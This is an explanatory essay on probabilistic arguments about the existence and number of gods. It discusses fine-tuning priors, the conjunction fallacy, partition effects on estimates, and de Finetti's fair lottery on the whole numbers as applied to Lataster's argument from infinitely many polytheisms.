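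McIntosh gives the generators lower priors because Nearing invented them to make theism look improbable. But a hypothesis invented for a bad reason may still be true. A better reason is that we cannot describe the generators without referring to the evidence, whereas "all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly good" does not mention it. So Nearing is wrong that theism is ad hoc in the same way.

However, a description that leaves out the evidence may also fail to make that evidence probable. Draper points out that the bare hypothesis of a designer with unknown aims gives us no reason to expect life, so fine-tuning does not support it. He says theism is more specific and so has a lower prior, but it can make life more probable because a perfectly good being would have a reason to create life. Collins agrees about the bare designer and no longer calls his argument a design argument.

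One could also make life certain on theism by adding that God wants a universe with life in it. Donahue rejects this shortcut for the same reason that Collins's invented demon fails. The prior of the longer hypothesis is

P(God exists) × P(God wants life, supposing that God exists).

If there is a 20 percent chance that God would want life, adding that desire to the hypothesis makes the evidence five times as probable but the prior one fifth as large. This only moves the uncertainty about what God would want from the likelihood to the prior.

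So theism's advantage over a tailored rival depends on how probable it is that a perfect being would want a world like ours. Collins argues that this is fairly probable. He says a hypothesis has *probabilistic tension* when one part of it is very improbable given the rest. His example is a defendant whose fingerprints seem to be on a murder weapon, and whose lawyer suggests that he is innocent and that somebody with almost identical fingerprints touched it. The story fits the evidence perfectly, but its second half is very improbable if the defendant is innocent. Collins finds no such tension in the idea that God wanted vulnerable creatures who can help or harm one another. He thinks such creatures are good overall, and that a perfectly good being would want whatever is good.

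Draper doubts that anyone would have predicted human beings from theism. An all-powerful being could have made far more impressive creatures, and in intelligence we are "a hair's breadth away from monkeys" compared with what was possible. Collins replies that God may have made those creatures too. But he concedes that the good of having vulnerable creatures almost certainly brings suffering with it, and that he can no longer treat the problem of evil as a separate question. These concessions make it less clear that a perfect being would want a world like ours, though theism is still much better off than a hypothesis devised to fit the data.

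Even if Collins is right, the argument from the value of life does not favour one god over all the others. Donahue defends it both for the perfect being of theism and for the much vaguer hypothesis that some mind beyond the universe designed it. He thinks the argument is stronger for a perfect being, which would help classical theism against an indifferent designer. But followers of Judaism, Christianity and Islam all describe their god as perfectly good, so the argument does not help us choose between those three.

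A believer in one of the ten gods might try to break the tie by saying that hers, unlike the others, wanted exactly this universe. That would raise the likelihood from 0.5 to 1. But the more detailed hypothesis could have at most half of her god's original prior, so the product would still be at most 0.005, no higher than for each of the other nine. The atheist writer Richard Carrier makes the same objection to people who try to rescue theism by positing what he calls a "Bizarro God". He says they end up with "an equally improbable theory".

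## Whether not knowing which god counts against there being one

When the order of the universe supported ten possible gods equally, none had a probability above about 9 percent, but the probability that one of the ten exists was 92 percent. If a critic asks which god exists, a defender of the general hypothesis can therefore say that she does not know and still think that one of them probably does.

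### Fifty suspects

A detective examines a house with a broken window and an empty jewel box. She thinks there is a 95 percent chance of a burglary and a 5 percent chance that the owner staged one to claim the insurance. She is sure that any burglar acted alone and was one of the fifty people who had the opportunity. She has no reason to suspect one of them more than another, so each has a 1.9 percent chance of being the burglar (95 ÷ 50).

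Suppose a detective thinks there is a 0.95 probability that one of fifty equally likely suspects committed a burglary. Each suspect probably did not do it, but it does not follow that probably nobody did, because the fifty probabilities still add up to 0.95. If the detective discovers that another fifty people had the opportunity, each suspect's probability drops from 0.019 to 0.0095, but the probability of a burglary does not drop. It might even go up, since more people could have committed one.

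The same holds for gods. A critic who names a thousand new gods has either divided the probability already assigned to gods among more candidates or pointed out more ways there could be a god. Neither makes "some god exists" less probable. To lower its probability by adding candidates, he must add candidates that are not gods, as Nearing did with his universe generators.

Some defenders of the fine-tuning argument now build this reply into their conclusion. The blog Catholic Areopagus (2024) first argues for "Design", the hypothesis that somebody intentionally made the universe able to support life. Design allows for one or more designers, with or without unlimited power, knowledge and goodness, and the blog treats the God of traditional theism as a separate hypothesis. Asking who the designers are is therefore not an objection to Design.

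### Machinery on the Moon

The philosopher William Lane Craig, in *Dawkins' Delusion*, asks us to imagine astronauts who find a pile of machinery on the far side of the Moon. They could reasonably conclude that intelligent beings made it, even if they had no idea who those beings were or how they got there. Craig is answering Dawkins's objection that a designer of the universe raises the question of who designed the designer. He replies that we can recognize the best explanation of something without having "an explanation of the explanation". If we always needed one, we would need an endless series of explanations, and science could explain nothing.

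One of Craig's readers objected that we can tell somebody made a tomahawk because we know that people make tomahawks, but nobody has ever seen anyone make a tree. In *Design Inferences and Familiarity*, Craig (2009) replies that he chose the example of machinery on the moon to forestall this objection. The astronauts who found it would know that no human being had left it there, and they might not even be able to guess what it was for. He says they could still tell it was designed, because its arrangement would be very improbable and would also fit a pattern we can specify independently. He concedes that one can doubt whether trees have this feature.

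The astronauts are ignorant in two ways, and Craig's reply works better for one than for the other. First, they do not know which beings left the machinery. Like the detective's ignorance, this does not weaken their conclusion that somebody made it, because that is true whichever beings did.

The astronauts also cannot explain *why* the beings they infer exist. The philosopher Colin McGinn, quoted in *Who designed the designer*, objects that the hypothesis of God "simply pushes the question back". Craig is right that this alone does not refute an explanation. Physicists accepted Newton's law of gravity for more than two centuries without knowing why masses attract each other. But an explanation does little good if its prior probability is no higher than that of the thing it explains, and a detail that badly needs explaining can be a sign of that. The astronauts avoid this problem because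 life on other planets was never wildly improbable. Dawkins thinks that a god is wildly improbable, while Craig thinks that a mind without a body is simple enough not to be. So being unable to explain a god is harmless only if the god's prior probability is reasonably high, which depends on whether simplicity is a good guide to priors.

Now suppose that one astronaut announces that the makers had six legs and worshipped the Sun. She is asserting these details without evidence, and she can't use the reply "I don't know which" because she has just claimed to know. A believer does the same if she argues from the order of the universe to a designer and then recites a creed as though the argument had established it.

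### Linda the bank teller

An unsupported detail makes a claim less probable, but this is easy to miss because detail often makes a claim more convincing. Tversky and Kahneman (1983) reported the classic experiments on this in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*. They described Linda as 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy and, as a student, cared about discrimination and joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. They then asked whether it was more probable that Linda is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement.

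Every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so the second statement cannot be more probable than the first. Most people chose it anyway, and Tversky and Kahneman called the mistake the *conjunction fallacy*. They then tried several ways to eliminate it.

| How they put the question | People asked | Share who favoured the feminist bank teller |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the more probable statement | 142 | 85% |
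| Rate the probability of each from 1 to 9 | 119 | 82% |
| The same, with "bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement" | 75 | 57% |
| Choose which statement to bet on for $10 | 60 | 56% |
| Rate each from 1 to 9, asking graduate students with several statistics courses | 64 | 36% |

The first four groups were undergraduates without training in statistics. Tversky and Kahneman also showed 58 of these students an argument for each answer. Sixty-five percent preferred the argument that Linda resembles a feminist more than she resembles a bank teller to the argument that some bank tellers are not feminists and Linda could be one of them. Expertise in a subject did not help much either. When 103 doctors ranked the symptoms a patient was likely to have, they ranked the combination of an unusual symptom and a typical one above the unusual symptom alone in 91 percent of direct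 comparisons.

Gerd Gigerenzer and other critics reply that "probable" has several meanings in ordinary speech, including "plausible", and that people who use it in one of these senses are not breaking a rule of probability. This may explain some of the answers, but it explains the bets less well, because that question did not use the word. In another test, 125 students could win real money by betting on a sequence of die rolls, and 65 percent picked a sequence that contained all of a shorter one on offer, so theirs could not come up without the shorter one coming up too.

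None of these questions was about religion, so the results do not show how people judge gods. But a creed could plausibly gain credibility from its detail, as the story about Linda did. A creed describes who made the world, why he did so and what he has done since, while the claim that some god or other exists leaves all of this out. Yet that claim is at least as probable as any creed that includes it, and a critic who dismisses it as too vague to be likely makes the students' mistake too.

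### What an open detail costs

The broken window is good evidence of a burglary because almost any of the fifty suspects would have had to break in. The detective can therefore know roughly what the burglar would have done without knowing which suspect it was. Possible gods differ much more than the suspects do. Some might want living things, some might want only stars, and others might want nothing outside themselves.

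This matters because a general hypothesis H has no likelihood apart from those of its versions, H₁ to Hₙ. Its likelihood is their average, with each version weighted by how probable it is if the general hypothesis is true:

P(E | H) = P(H₁ | H) × P(E | H₁) + … + P(Hₙ | H) × P(E | Hₙ).

Suppose there are 100 equally probable kinds of designer, and only 5 of them might make living things. Even if those 5 were certain to do so, the probability of living things, given that there is a designer, would be 5 × 0.01 × 1 = 0.05. If they were only inclined to, the probability would be lower.

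If living things have a probability of 0.05 given a designer, whether their existence supports a designer depends on how probable they are without one. If that probability were 0.001, their existence would favour a designer by a Bayes factor of 50. A probability of 0.05 would favour neither side, and a probability of 0.5 would favour there being no designer by a factor of 10. So leaving the designer's aims open weakens any evidence that depends on those aims, but does not make the hypothesis useless. Catholic Areopagus avoids this problem because its "Design" hypothesis specifies that the universe was made to support life, and leaves open only how many designers there were and what else they were like. But that definition excludes every designer with other aims, so "Design" has a lower prior than "there is a designer".

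Believers who want to avoid both a low prior and a low likelihood often take the prior from the general hypothesis and the likelihood from a specific one. In *Fine-Tuning and Confirmation Theory*, Manley calls this "retconning", after the practice of revising a story's past to fit a new episode. Suppose the prior probability is 0.4 that there is a designer and 0.6 that there isn't, and the probability of living things without a designer is 0.01.

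| Hypothesis set against "no designer" | Prior | Likelihood of living things | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some designer | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 77% |
| A designer who wants living things | 0.02 | 1 | 0.02 | 77% |
| Retconned: prior from the first row, likelihood from the second | 0.40 | 1 | 0.40 | 99% |

Adding "and it wants living things" raises the likelihood and cuts the prior by the same factor, as with the desire that Donahue refused to add. Here the factor is twenty, and the posterior stays at 77 percent. The 99 percent in the last row is not the posterior of any hypothesis.

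In Manley's historical example, Lodovico delle Colombe, an opponent of Galileo, held the traditional view that the Moon is a perfect sphere. When Galileo's telescope showed mountains and hollows, Colombe proposed that a clear, undetectable crystal fills the hollows and makes the surface smooth. This perfectly fits what Galileo saw. But a covering could have been liquid, ice or crystal, visible or invisible, smooth or rough, and Colombe had no reason to expect his combination until he needed it. He treated this one detailed version as being as credible as the simple claim that the Moon is round.

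The blogger Scott Alexander makes a similar complaint about gods in Astral Codex Ten's *Why I'm Staying Out Of The Substack Religion Debate*. He imagines a society that seriously debates whether aliens helped Napoleon. Supporters of the alien theory can explain anything, including his victories against the odds and his final defeat, by saying that the aliens wanted it. Alexander concludes that we should penalize any explanation in which a powerful hidden being wanted what happened. The averaged likelihood already includes such a penalty, because only a minute share of possible aliens would want a Corsican officer to conquer Europe and then lose it. His career is therefore hardly more probable if there are powerful aliens than if there are none.

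Alexander also quotes an answer from the writer Matthew Adelstein, who grants that a limitless mind is only one of infinitely many conceivable designers but thinks it is much simpler than the rest. If he is right, that designer should get far more than an equal share of the weight, and the average will be close to the likelihood on that version. The figure of 5 in 100 is only an illustration, and anyone who can justify different weights can use them.

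Swinburne has another way of raising the average. According to M. C. Bradley, Swinburne argues that conscious life is objectively good, so a good designer has a reason to make it whatever else the designer is like. Bradley replies that this works only for people who think that things can be good independently of what anyone feels about them. If we drop that assumption and say only that the traditional God happens to value conscious life, then for each possible lifeless universe we can describe a different god who happens to value that universe. A designer in general then gives us no more reason to expect life than to expect any one of those lifeless universes.

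### Sober's demand and McGrew's reply

Taking the average requires some idea of how probable a designer's various possible aims are, and the philosopher of science Elliott Sober doubts that we have one. He argues that we cannot say how probable the human eye would be if somebody designed it until we know what the designer wanted and was able to do, and that we need evidence for this besides the eye itself. We have such evidence for a watch, because we know a good deal about watchmakers, but we have none for a designer of living things. Sober makes the same objection to critics who say that no competent designer would have given the panda its clumsy thumb, since they too are guessing at the designer's aims.

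Lutz (2025), in *Intelligent Design, Testability, and Heuristics*, sides with Sober. He concludes that intelligent design, the theory that an unspecified intelligence produced living things, is not testable. Its supporters might use it as a starting point for a testable theory, but they would have to specify the designer.

Bradley's example of a shuffled pack of cards shows why Sober's demand is attractive. The pack comes out in perfect numerical order, suit by suit. If only chance is at work, each of the 52! possible orders (about 8 followed by 67 zeros) is equally improbable. We suspect a prankster when we see this one because we know people treat it as special. Someone who knew nothing about cards or card players would have no reason to suspect anything.

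However, the demand as Sober states it looks too strict. Craig's astronauts know nothing about the aims of whoever left the machinery. But any visitors to the Moon would almost certainly have needed machines, and travellers often leave equipment behind, so a large share of possible visitors would have left something of the kind. The astronauts can therefore give the machinery a respectable average probability across possible visitors without knowing why the visitors came. This does not help a believer much, because nothing comparable tells us that a mind outside the universe would need or want living things.

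McGrew (2018), in *Of Generic Gods and Generic Men*, rejects the demand for a different reason. She is answering the philosopher Thomas Crisp, who doubts that the historical evidence for Jesus's resurrection can raise the probability of a god very much. Crisp says that minimal theism, the claim that there is some god, "tells us almost nothing about this being", so we have no idea whether such a god would leave us evidence like this. He thinks the Bayes factor in favour of minimal theism is either impossible to estimate or not far above 1. Even a factor as high as 2 would raise a starting probability of 50 percent to only about 67 percent.

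McGrew objects that evidence can strongly favour a hypothesis that gave us no reason to expect it, and that we can often judge the ratio of two probabilities without knowing either of them. Suppose a letter had one chance in a million of arriving if a hypothesis were true and one in a billion if it were false. Its arrival would be very surprising either way, but it would favour the hypothesis by a factor of 1,000.

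McGrew's example is an email from a man in Croatia who wants to discuss philosophy. She supposes that she has never heard of Croatia and has no idea how many Croatians care about philosophy or write to strangers. Knowing only that Croatians exist would not lead her to expect the message. By Crisp's reasoning, the email would therefore not be good evidence that a Croatian had written to her. McGrew argues that the same reasoning would make it hard to infer contact with any other agent. She thinks this mistake is common among philosophers of science as well as philosophers of religion.

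McGrew is right about the arithmetic, and it is a good answer to anyone who thinks that evidence must be predictable to count. But in her example she lacks knowledge only about Croatians. She knows that human beings exist, write emails and get curious about philosophy, which is the sort of independent knowledge Sober asks for. Without such knowledge, the fact that the evidence is very improbable under the rival hypothesis proves nothing. The twenty die rolls in Collins's story, for example, were extremely improbable by chance but were not evidence of a demon.

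McGrew argues that the resurrection is different because Jesus claimed that God had sent him, so raising him from the dead would be an intelligible way for a god to endorse him and communicate with people. This assumes little about what a god might want, and it may be enough if natural explanations of the evidence are as poor as she believes. She describes the probability of that evidence without a god as "almost inexpressibly low". A sceptic who thinks grieving followers can become convinced of a resurrection without a miracle will put that probability far higher and so get a much smaller Bayes factor.

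*Sceptical theists*, who tell us not to guess at God's reasons, hold that suffering is no evidence against God because we cannot say how probable it would be if God existed. Manley points out that they can then hardly say how probable life would be if God existed. If they reject the argument from suffering on these grounds, they must also give up the fine-tuning argument, unless they can explain why the judgement about life is safer than the one about suffering.

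So the number of possible gods is no reason to doubt that there is one, and a person who believes only in "some god" can leave its identity open indefinitely. But if she wants the world to count as evidence for that god, she needs some idea of what a god would be likely to do.

None of this helps someone who believes in one particular god. McGinn imagines a person having to choose between two gods when no evidence favours either. He allows that the person might reasonably suspend judgement, but says it would be irrational to believe in one and not the other. A stronger case that one of them exists would not change that, just as the detective would not know whom to arrest merely from proof that there had been a burglary.

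## Equal shares, and why they depend on how the possibilities are listed

Someone choosing between two gods, with no evidence favouring either, will naturally give them the same probability. This is the principle of indifference, and it works well for dice and lotteries. To apply it to gods we need a list of the possibilities, and each god's share of the probability depends on which list we use.

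### One question, five lists

Suppose we have no idea how many gods exist. If we list the possibilities as "no god, one god, many gods", equal shares give "one god" a probability of 1/3. But we could also list them as "no god, one god, two gods" and so on up to nine, assuming for simplicity that there are no more than nine. This list has ten entries, so "one god" gets 1/10. We have learned nothing new about gods, but splitting "many gods" into eight entries has raised its share from 1/3 to 8/10.

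*Slicing Up the Metaphysical Pie*, a post on the blog Secular Frontier, counts the possibilities in more detail. It starts from Swinburne's analysis of God as a person with unlimited freedom, power and knowledge, and adds a fourth characteristic, how long the god lasts. If a god can have each of these to a finite or an infinite degree, there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 kinds of god. Belief in two gods then has 136 versions, 16 with gods of the same kind and 120 with gods of different kinds. The blogger thinks two degrees are too few, because "finite power" covers both an ant and a being that can lift a trillion tons. Splitting the finite degree into human and superhuman gives 81 kinds of god, 3,321 possible pairs and 91,881 possible trios.

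Here is what happens if every entry on a list gets an equal share:

| List | Entries | No god | One god | Several gods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No god, one god, many gods | 3 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Every number from none to nine | 10 | 10% | 10% | 80% |
| 16 kinds of god, at most two gods | 153 | 0.7% | 10.5% | 88.9% |
| 81 kinds of god, at most two gods | 3,403 | 0.03% | 2.4% | 97.6% |
| 81 kinds of god, at most three gods | 95,284 | 0.001% | 0.09% | 99.9% |

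A critic could cite the bottom row against belief in one god, but he would also have to accept the "no god" column. In each of the last three lists, atheism and the eternal, unlimited god of Western theism are each a single entry, so they have the same tiny probability. He might reasonably answer that atheism also comes in many versions, since a godless world could have any of countless laws of nature, and that each version deserves its own entry. But the probability of atheism would then depend on how finely he describes godless worlds, and a theist can always describe her gods more finely.

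With a die, we know which list of possibilities to use. "Six" and "not six" cover every outcome, but nobody gives "six" a probability of 1/2, because we know that the die has six faces and that its shape favours none of them. We have no comparable reason to treat "two gods" and "three gods" like two faces of one die. Using the most detailed list doesn't help, because somebody can always add another detail. Statisticians sometimes group similar hypotheses before dividing the probability, which makes the shares less sensitive to extra entries, but someone still has to choose the groups.

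### How a list sways people's estimates

People's probability estimates tend towards equal shares for the possibilities on whatever list a question suggests. Ding and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty*, describe the classic experiments on this, which Craig Fox and Yuval Rottenstreich published in 2003, and report their attempt to repeat them.

Fox and Rottenstreich asked some people how probable it was that Sunday would be hotter than every other day of the next week. That wording suggests two possibilities, that it will be or that it won't. They asked others how probable it was that the hottest day would be Sunday, which suggests seven. Both questions are about the same event, but someone who knows nothing about the forecast and divides the probability equally will answer 1/2 to the first and 1/7 to the second. Across three questions of this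 kind, 49 percent of answers to the many-outcome wording were exactly the equal share, such as 1/7 for Sunday. Only 19 percent of answers to the two-outcome wording were that same figure.

The effect persisted when people had some evidence. Fox and Rottenstreich showed people part of a letter recommending a job candidate and asked for the probability that the candidate would succeed. The median answer was 40 percent when the wording suggested success or failure, and 23 percent when it suggested a field of candidates. The groups were small, with 32 and 41 people.

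Ding and Feldman recruited 603 Americans online. They found the effect again in most scenarios, including the job candidate, but it was weaker than in the original. They found no consistent effect for one of the three weather-type questions or in a test where people chose whether to take a gamble. In the original test, 23 percent had taken the gamble with one wording and 11 percent with the other.

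Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, explain the drift by proposing that people begin by giving every event on the list the same probability, then adjust too little for what they know. Their five studies found the bias for both separate events and continuous quantities. It was weaker when people knew more about the subject, but top experts in decision analysis still showed it. *Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities* reports two studies in which untrained people gave lower and upper limits for a probability instead of a single figure, and these limits also depended on the list.

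Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, studied a related effect called *unpacking*. People judge a hypothesis more probable when someone spells out its parts, and less probable when someone spells out the parts of its rivals. For example, people give a higher probability to "homicide by an acquaintance or by a stranger" than to "homicide", though both cover the same deaths. When there are more than two possibilities, people's estimates for the parts of a hypothesis tend to add up to more than their estimate for the whole.

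If the pattern found with Sundays and job candidates also holds for gods, a Christian who weighs her religion against "some other view" will give it a higher probability than if she weighs it against Islam, Hinduism, Buddhism and naturalism by name. Longer lists therefore favor critics of religion over believers. A long list can be useful, since it may remind her of serious rivals she had overlooked. But her estimate should then fall because of how plausible she finds those rivals, not because the list is longer.

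### Endless lists of gods

Equal shares shrink as a list grows, so an endless list seems to leave nothing for any one entry. Lataster and Philipse (2017), in *The problem of polytheisms*, use this against monotheism in their "argument from infinitely many alternatives". They argue that there could be two gods, or three, or any larger number, while monotheism covers only one case. They conclude that if there are any gods at all, there is almost certainly more than one. They also consider the objection that the number of possible accounts of the gods should be limited, and decide that their argument survives it. Lataster also argues in *The (Overwhelming) Improbability of Classical (and Christian) Theism* (2017) that polytheism is preferable as a "catch-all" hypothesis, one that covers every case its rival leaves out.

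In *The Problem of Alternative Monotheisms*, Lataster grants for the sake of argument that exactly one god exists and asks which one. He starts with the god of classical theism and varies its attributes. One possible god knows *x* facts about the world, another knows *x* + 1, and so on without end. A god could also be less than all-powerful, moderately good or morally indifferent. Lataster adds gods who reveal themselves to somebody other than us, such as sheep, dinosaurs or a species that does not exist yet.

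He then supposes that all of these gods are equally plausible beforehand and that each makes the evidence equally probable. Finding out that the real one is the god of classical theism would be like rolling a particular number on "an infinitely sided die". He writes the probability as 1/∞ and treats it as effectively zero. This is the part of his case that depends on equal shares. He also discusses simplicity, evil gods and how some rivals might explain the evidence better.

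### A fair lottery on the whole numbers

In *The problem of invoking infinite polytheisms*, Mark Saward (2017) makes three objections to the argument about polytheism. One is that Lataster and Philipse rely on two principles that contradict each other, the principle of indifference and countable additivity.

Countable additivity extends the addition rule to endless lists. It applies to any list whose entries we can number 1, 2, 3 and so on:

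P(A₁ or A₂ or A₃ or …) = P(A₁) + P(A₂) + P(A₃) + …

The sum on the right is the value that the running total approaches as we add more terms.

The mathematician Bruno de Finetti showed the clash with an imaginary lottery. In the version told in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *God's Lottery*, God picks a positive whole number, every number has the same chance, and the holder of the winning ticket receives eternal salvation. What is the probability that ticket 7 wins?

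Suppose it is some positive number, such as one in a thousand. Every other ticket must have the same probability, so the first 1,001 tickets together have a probability of 1.001. That is impossible, because no probability can exceed 1. With any smaller positive number, the total still passes 1 after enough tickets.

Now suppose each ticket has a probability of zero. By countable additivity, the probability that some ticket wins is then 0 + 0 + 0 + …, which is zero. But God is certain to pick a number, so it should be 1. A fair lottery on the whole numbers therefore breaks the rules of probability whether the equal shares are positive or zero. So does giving equal shares to "one god, two gods, three gods" and so on, or to Lataster's gods who know *x* facts, *x* + 1 facts and so on.

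### Giving up equality

The simplest solution is to let the shares differ. The first entry can get 1/2, the second 1/4, the third 1/8, and so on, with each share half the one before, so every entry has a positive probability. The running totals are 1/2, 3/4, 7/8, 15/16 and so on, which get as close to 1 as we like without passing it, so countable additivity holds.

If these entries are the possible numbers of gods, supposing that there is at least one, then monotheism gets 1/2 and the infinitely many polytheisms share the other half. We could instead give monotheism 90 percent, belief in two gods 5 percent, belief in three 2.5 percent, and keep halving, so that the polytheisms get 10 percent in total. Or we could give monotheism 1 percent and each later entry 99 percent of the one before, which leaves 99 percent for polytheism. So we can't work out whether the polytheisms are together more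 probable than monotheism just from the fact that there are infinitely many of them.

De Finetti disliked this solution because any such assignment must put nearly all the probability on a finite number of entries. In the halving series, the first ten get 1,023/1,024, or 99.9 percent. He thought it strange that a purely formal rule should force us to favour some tickets so heavily when we may have no reason to. His complaint has some force for a lottery, where we stipulated that no ticket is special, but less for gods, because a believer who favours one god need not accept that they are all alike.

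### Keeping equality and paying for it

De Finetti preferred to give up countable additivity. He kept the ordinary addition rule for finite lists, and gave each ticket a probability of zero and the whole lottery a probability of 1.

If we treat the number of gods this way, monotheism has a probability of zero, as Lataster and Philipse would like, but so does belief in exactly two gods or exactly twelve. The addition rule still holds for finite lists, so "fewer than a billion gods" also has a probability of zero. Anyone who accepts that there are gods would have to be certain that there are more than a billion of them, and more than any other number we could name. This rules out both the God of Abraham and the pantheons that people have actually worshipped.

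Giving up countable additivity also has odd consequences in general, not only for arguments about gods. Howson (2024) reviews several in *Beyond finite additivity*. If you think each ticket has no chance of winning, you should be willing to promise, free of charge, to pay a dollar if ticket 1 wins, and to make the same promise about every other ticket. Some ticket will win, so you are sure to lose a dollar. De Finetti knew this and replied that only finite sets of bets should count as a test of consistency.

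Howson thinks an example by the mathematician Lester Dubins is more serious. A whole number is about to appear on a screen. You think there is a 50 percent chance that it comes from a fair lottery on all the whole numbers, and a 50 percent chance that it comes from an unequal lottery in which 1, 2, 3 and so on have probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Suppose 7 appears. It had a probability of 1/128 in the unequal lottery and zero in the fair one, so Bayes's rule makes you certain that the lottery was unequal. Any other number would have had the same effect. So you know before looking that you will become certain the lottery was unequal, yet you now think there is only a 50 percent chance that it is. De Finetti's answer was that such results seem "paradoxical only until we become accustomed to them". Howson considers them close to a contradiction.

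Howson also points out that a weaker rule than countable additivity rules out the fair lottery. The rule is that if every claim on an endless numbered list has a probability of 1, then so does the claim that they are all true. In de Finetti's lottery, each ticket has a probability of 1 of losing, so by Howson's rule it is certain that they will all lose, which contradicts the fact that one must win. He thinks we should accept this rule because certainty ought to carry over from premises to whatever follows from them. He leaves open whether we should accept countable additivity in full.

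A more technical way to keep the lottery fair is to use a number system that includes *infinitesimals*, positive numbers smaller than 1/10, 1/1,000 and every other ordinary fraction. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Sylvia Wenmackers and Leon Horsten used such a system in 2013 to give every ticket the same positive chance. Probabilities are then no longer ordinary numbers, and countable additivity still fails in its usual form. If a god has an infinitesimal prior, evidence that is a million times more probable if that god exists than if one of its rivals does makes little difference, because a million times an infinitesimal is still an infinitesimal.

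Even with an endless list, the shares can depend on the order in which we write it. One natural way to find the share of even-numbered tickets is to calculate their fraction among the first ten, the first thousand, the first million, and see what value it approaches. For even numbers, that value is one half. The same method can be applied to infinitely many good gods and infinitely many bad ones. If we list them alternately, the fraction of good gods approaches one half. If we list one good god, then two bad ones, and repeat the pattern, it approaches one third. Both lists include every god, because neither kind ever runs out.

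### Replacing infinity with a googol

Lataster anticipates that some readers will object to dividing by infinity. In a footnote, he suggests that they instead imagine a longer and longer list of gods, and says that a googol would be enough. Each god would then have a probability of one in a googol. These shares add up to exactly 1, so there is no contradiction.

But the limit of a googol gods is arbitrary. Saward's second objection is that other ways of dividing the possibilities are just as reasonable as Lataster and Philipse's, and give different answers. If the possibilities are "one god" and "more than one god", monotheism gets a probability of 1/2. If each number of gods up to a googol is a separate possibility, it gets one in a googol. Lataster's footnote removes the contradiction, but to defend the tiny share he would have to show that his division is better than the others.

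Evidence can also overcome a prior of one in a googol. Two packs of cards, shuffled separately, have about 6 × 10¹³⁵ possible results, far more than a googol, yet anyone can learn the exact order by looking at the cards. Looking works because any other order would almost certainly have looked different. Lataster's gods are harder to tell apart, because it is hard to think of an observation that would be more probable if the creator knew *x* facts than if it knew *x* + 1.

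Lataster (2019), in *The Problem of Polytheisms Remains*, rightly replies that Saward has not shown that polytheism is improbable or that philosophers should favour monotheism. An objection to one way of setting priors does not supply a better way, and a monotheist who argues from evidence still needs a prior. This is presumably why Lataster finds "extreme agnosticism" a bizarre position for such a monotheist.

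However, he also says that extreme agnosticism still lets us call monotheism improbable. That does not follow if the agnosticism covers the priors themselves. Someone who cannot say whether the prior of monotheism is 90 percent, a third or nearly nothing cannot say that it is below one half. She can say that nobody has shown monotheism to be probable, which is a weaker claim.

### Ten fingers

Saward's third objection is that the argument proves too much, because we could use it against many positions that should not be so easy to refute. The philosopher Alexander Pruss illustrates the problem with a parody in which someone argues against the Trinity. This person reasons that there are infinitely many positive numbers, so the probability that God is exactly *n* persons is low for any given *n*, including three. Pruss says one might as well argue that he probably does not have ten fingers,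 since there are infinitely many numbers of fingers he could have.

Pruss grants that both arguments count for something, but he thinks they are very weak, because better evidence easily outweighs them. A finite version shows how. Suppose that you give equal probabilities to having any number of fingers from 1 to 1,000, so that ten has a prior of 0.1 percent. You then count your fingers and get ten. If people miscount 1 percent of the time, and their mistakes are spread evenly over the 999 wrong numbers, the count of ten had a probability of 0.99 if you have ten fingers and about 0.00001 if you have any other number. The posterior probability that you have ten fingers is

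(0.001 × 0.99) ÷ (0.001 × 0.99 + 0.999 × 0.00001) ≈ 0.99.

One count has raised the probability from 0.1 percent to 99 percent.

If the prior had been exactly zero, as in de Finetti's solution, counting our fingers could not have raised it. But we can find out how many fingers we have, so it was a mistake to start at zero.

The parody does not help every believer, though. It works because we can count our fingers, and if we had some other number, we would count ten only by mistake. To learn the number of persons in God, Pruss relies on the sources of Christian teaching. Someone who thinks those sources would be much the same whether God were one person or three has no such evidence, so for her the probability that God is three persons stays low.

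### Degrees of goodness

The philosopher Michael Tooley argued in 2008 that atheism is the default position. *A Default Argument for Atheism*, a blog post, lays out his argument and tries to strengthen it. The argument is that an all-powerful, all-knowing being must be morally good, morally bad or indifferent. These are equally probable before we look at any evidence, so the probability that the being is good is 1/3. The post concludes that God has a prior of 1/3, and that anyone forced to bet before seeing the evidence should bet on atheism.

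According to the post, this argument is too generous to theism. The 1/3 is the probability that such a being is good *if* it exists, so by the conjunction rule God's prior is at most 1/3.

The limit also depends on listing three possibilities. It rises to 1/2 if we list only "perfectly good" and "not perfectly good", and falls to 1/5 if we list five grades of goodness. The blogger argues that if goodness comes in infinitely many degrees and God must have the highest, the prior of God is zero or infinitesimal. He compares God to a solid that pops into existence with some mass, volume and velocity. Before looking, we should not expect all three to be exactly 6 units, since each could have had any of infinitely many values.

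One commenter doubted the equal shares. He argued that a being that knows every moral truth, is fully rational and can do anything would do what is right, so its goodness follows from its other attributes. The blogger replied that a person can know his duty and not want to do it, and said that he himself knows he should give more to charity but lacks the desire. He added that he could make the same argument using degrees of power instead of goodness. The commenter's reasoning is controversial, but if it has any merit, a good all-knowing being is more probable than a bad one, and the three possibilities should not have equal shares.

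The blogger's argument avoids the problem with the fair lottery if degrees of goodness are like points on a line. There are too many points on a line to number them 1, 2, 3 and so on, so we cannot use countable additivity to add up their probabilities. Statisticians routinely give every exact point a probability of zero and give positive probabilities only to ranges, such as a mass between 5.9 and 6.1 units. This causes little trouble in practice because, as Howson notes, nobody measures a quantity to infinitely many decimal places. The blogger therefore has good reason to doubt that we could learn that the solid's mass is exactly 6. He accepts that evidence could support a being whose goodness lies in some high range, but he thinks that a being with less than the highest degree would not deserve to be called God.

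Equal shares over a range also depend on how we describe the range. In an example that the philosopher Bas van Fraassen made well known, a factory makes cubes with sides of up to 2 centimetres. If we spread the probability evenly over the possible lengths, the probability that the next cube has sides of 1 centimetre or less is 1/2. But the largest possible cube has a volume of 8 cubic centimetres, and a cube with sides of 1 centimetre has a volume of 1, so if we spread the probability evenly over the possible volumes, the answer is 1/8. A range of "very good" gods would raise the same problem, and there is no agreed unit of goodness to settle which scale to use.

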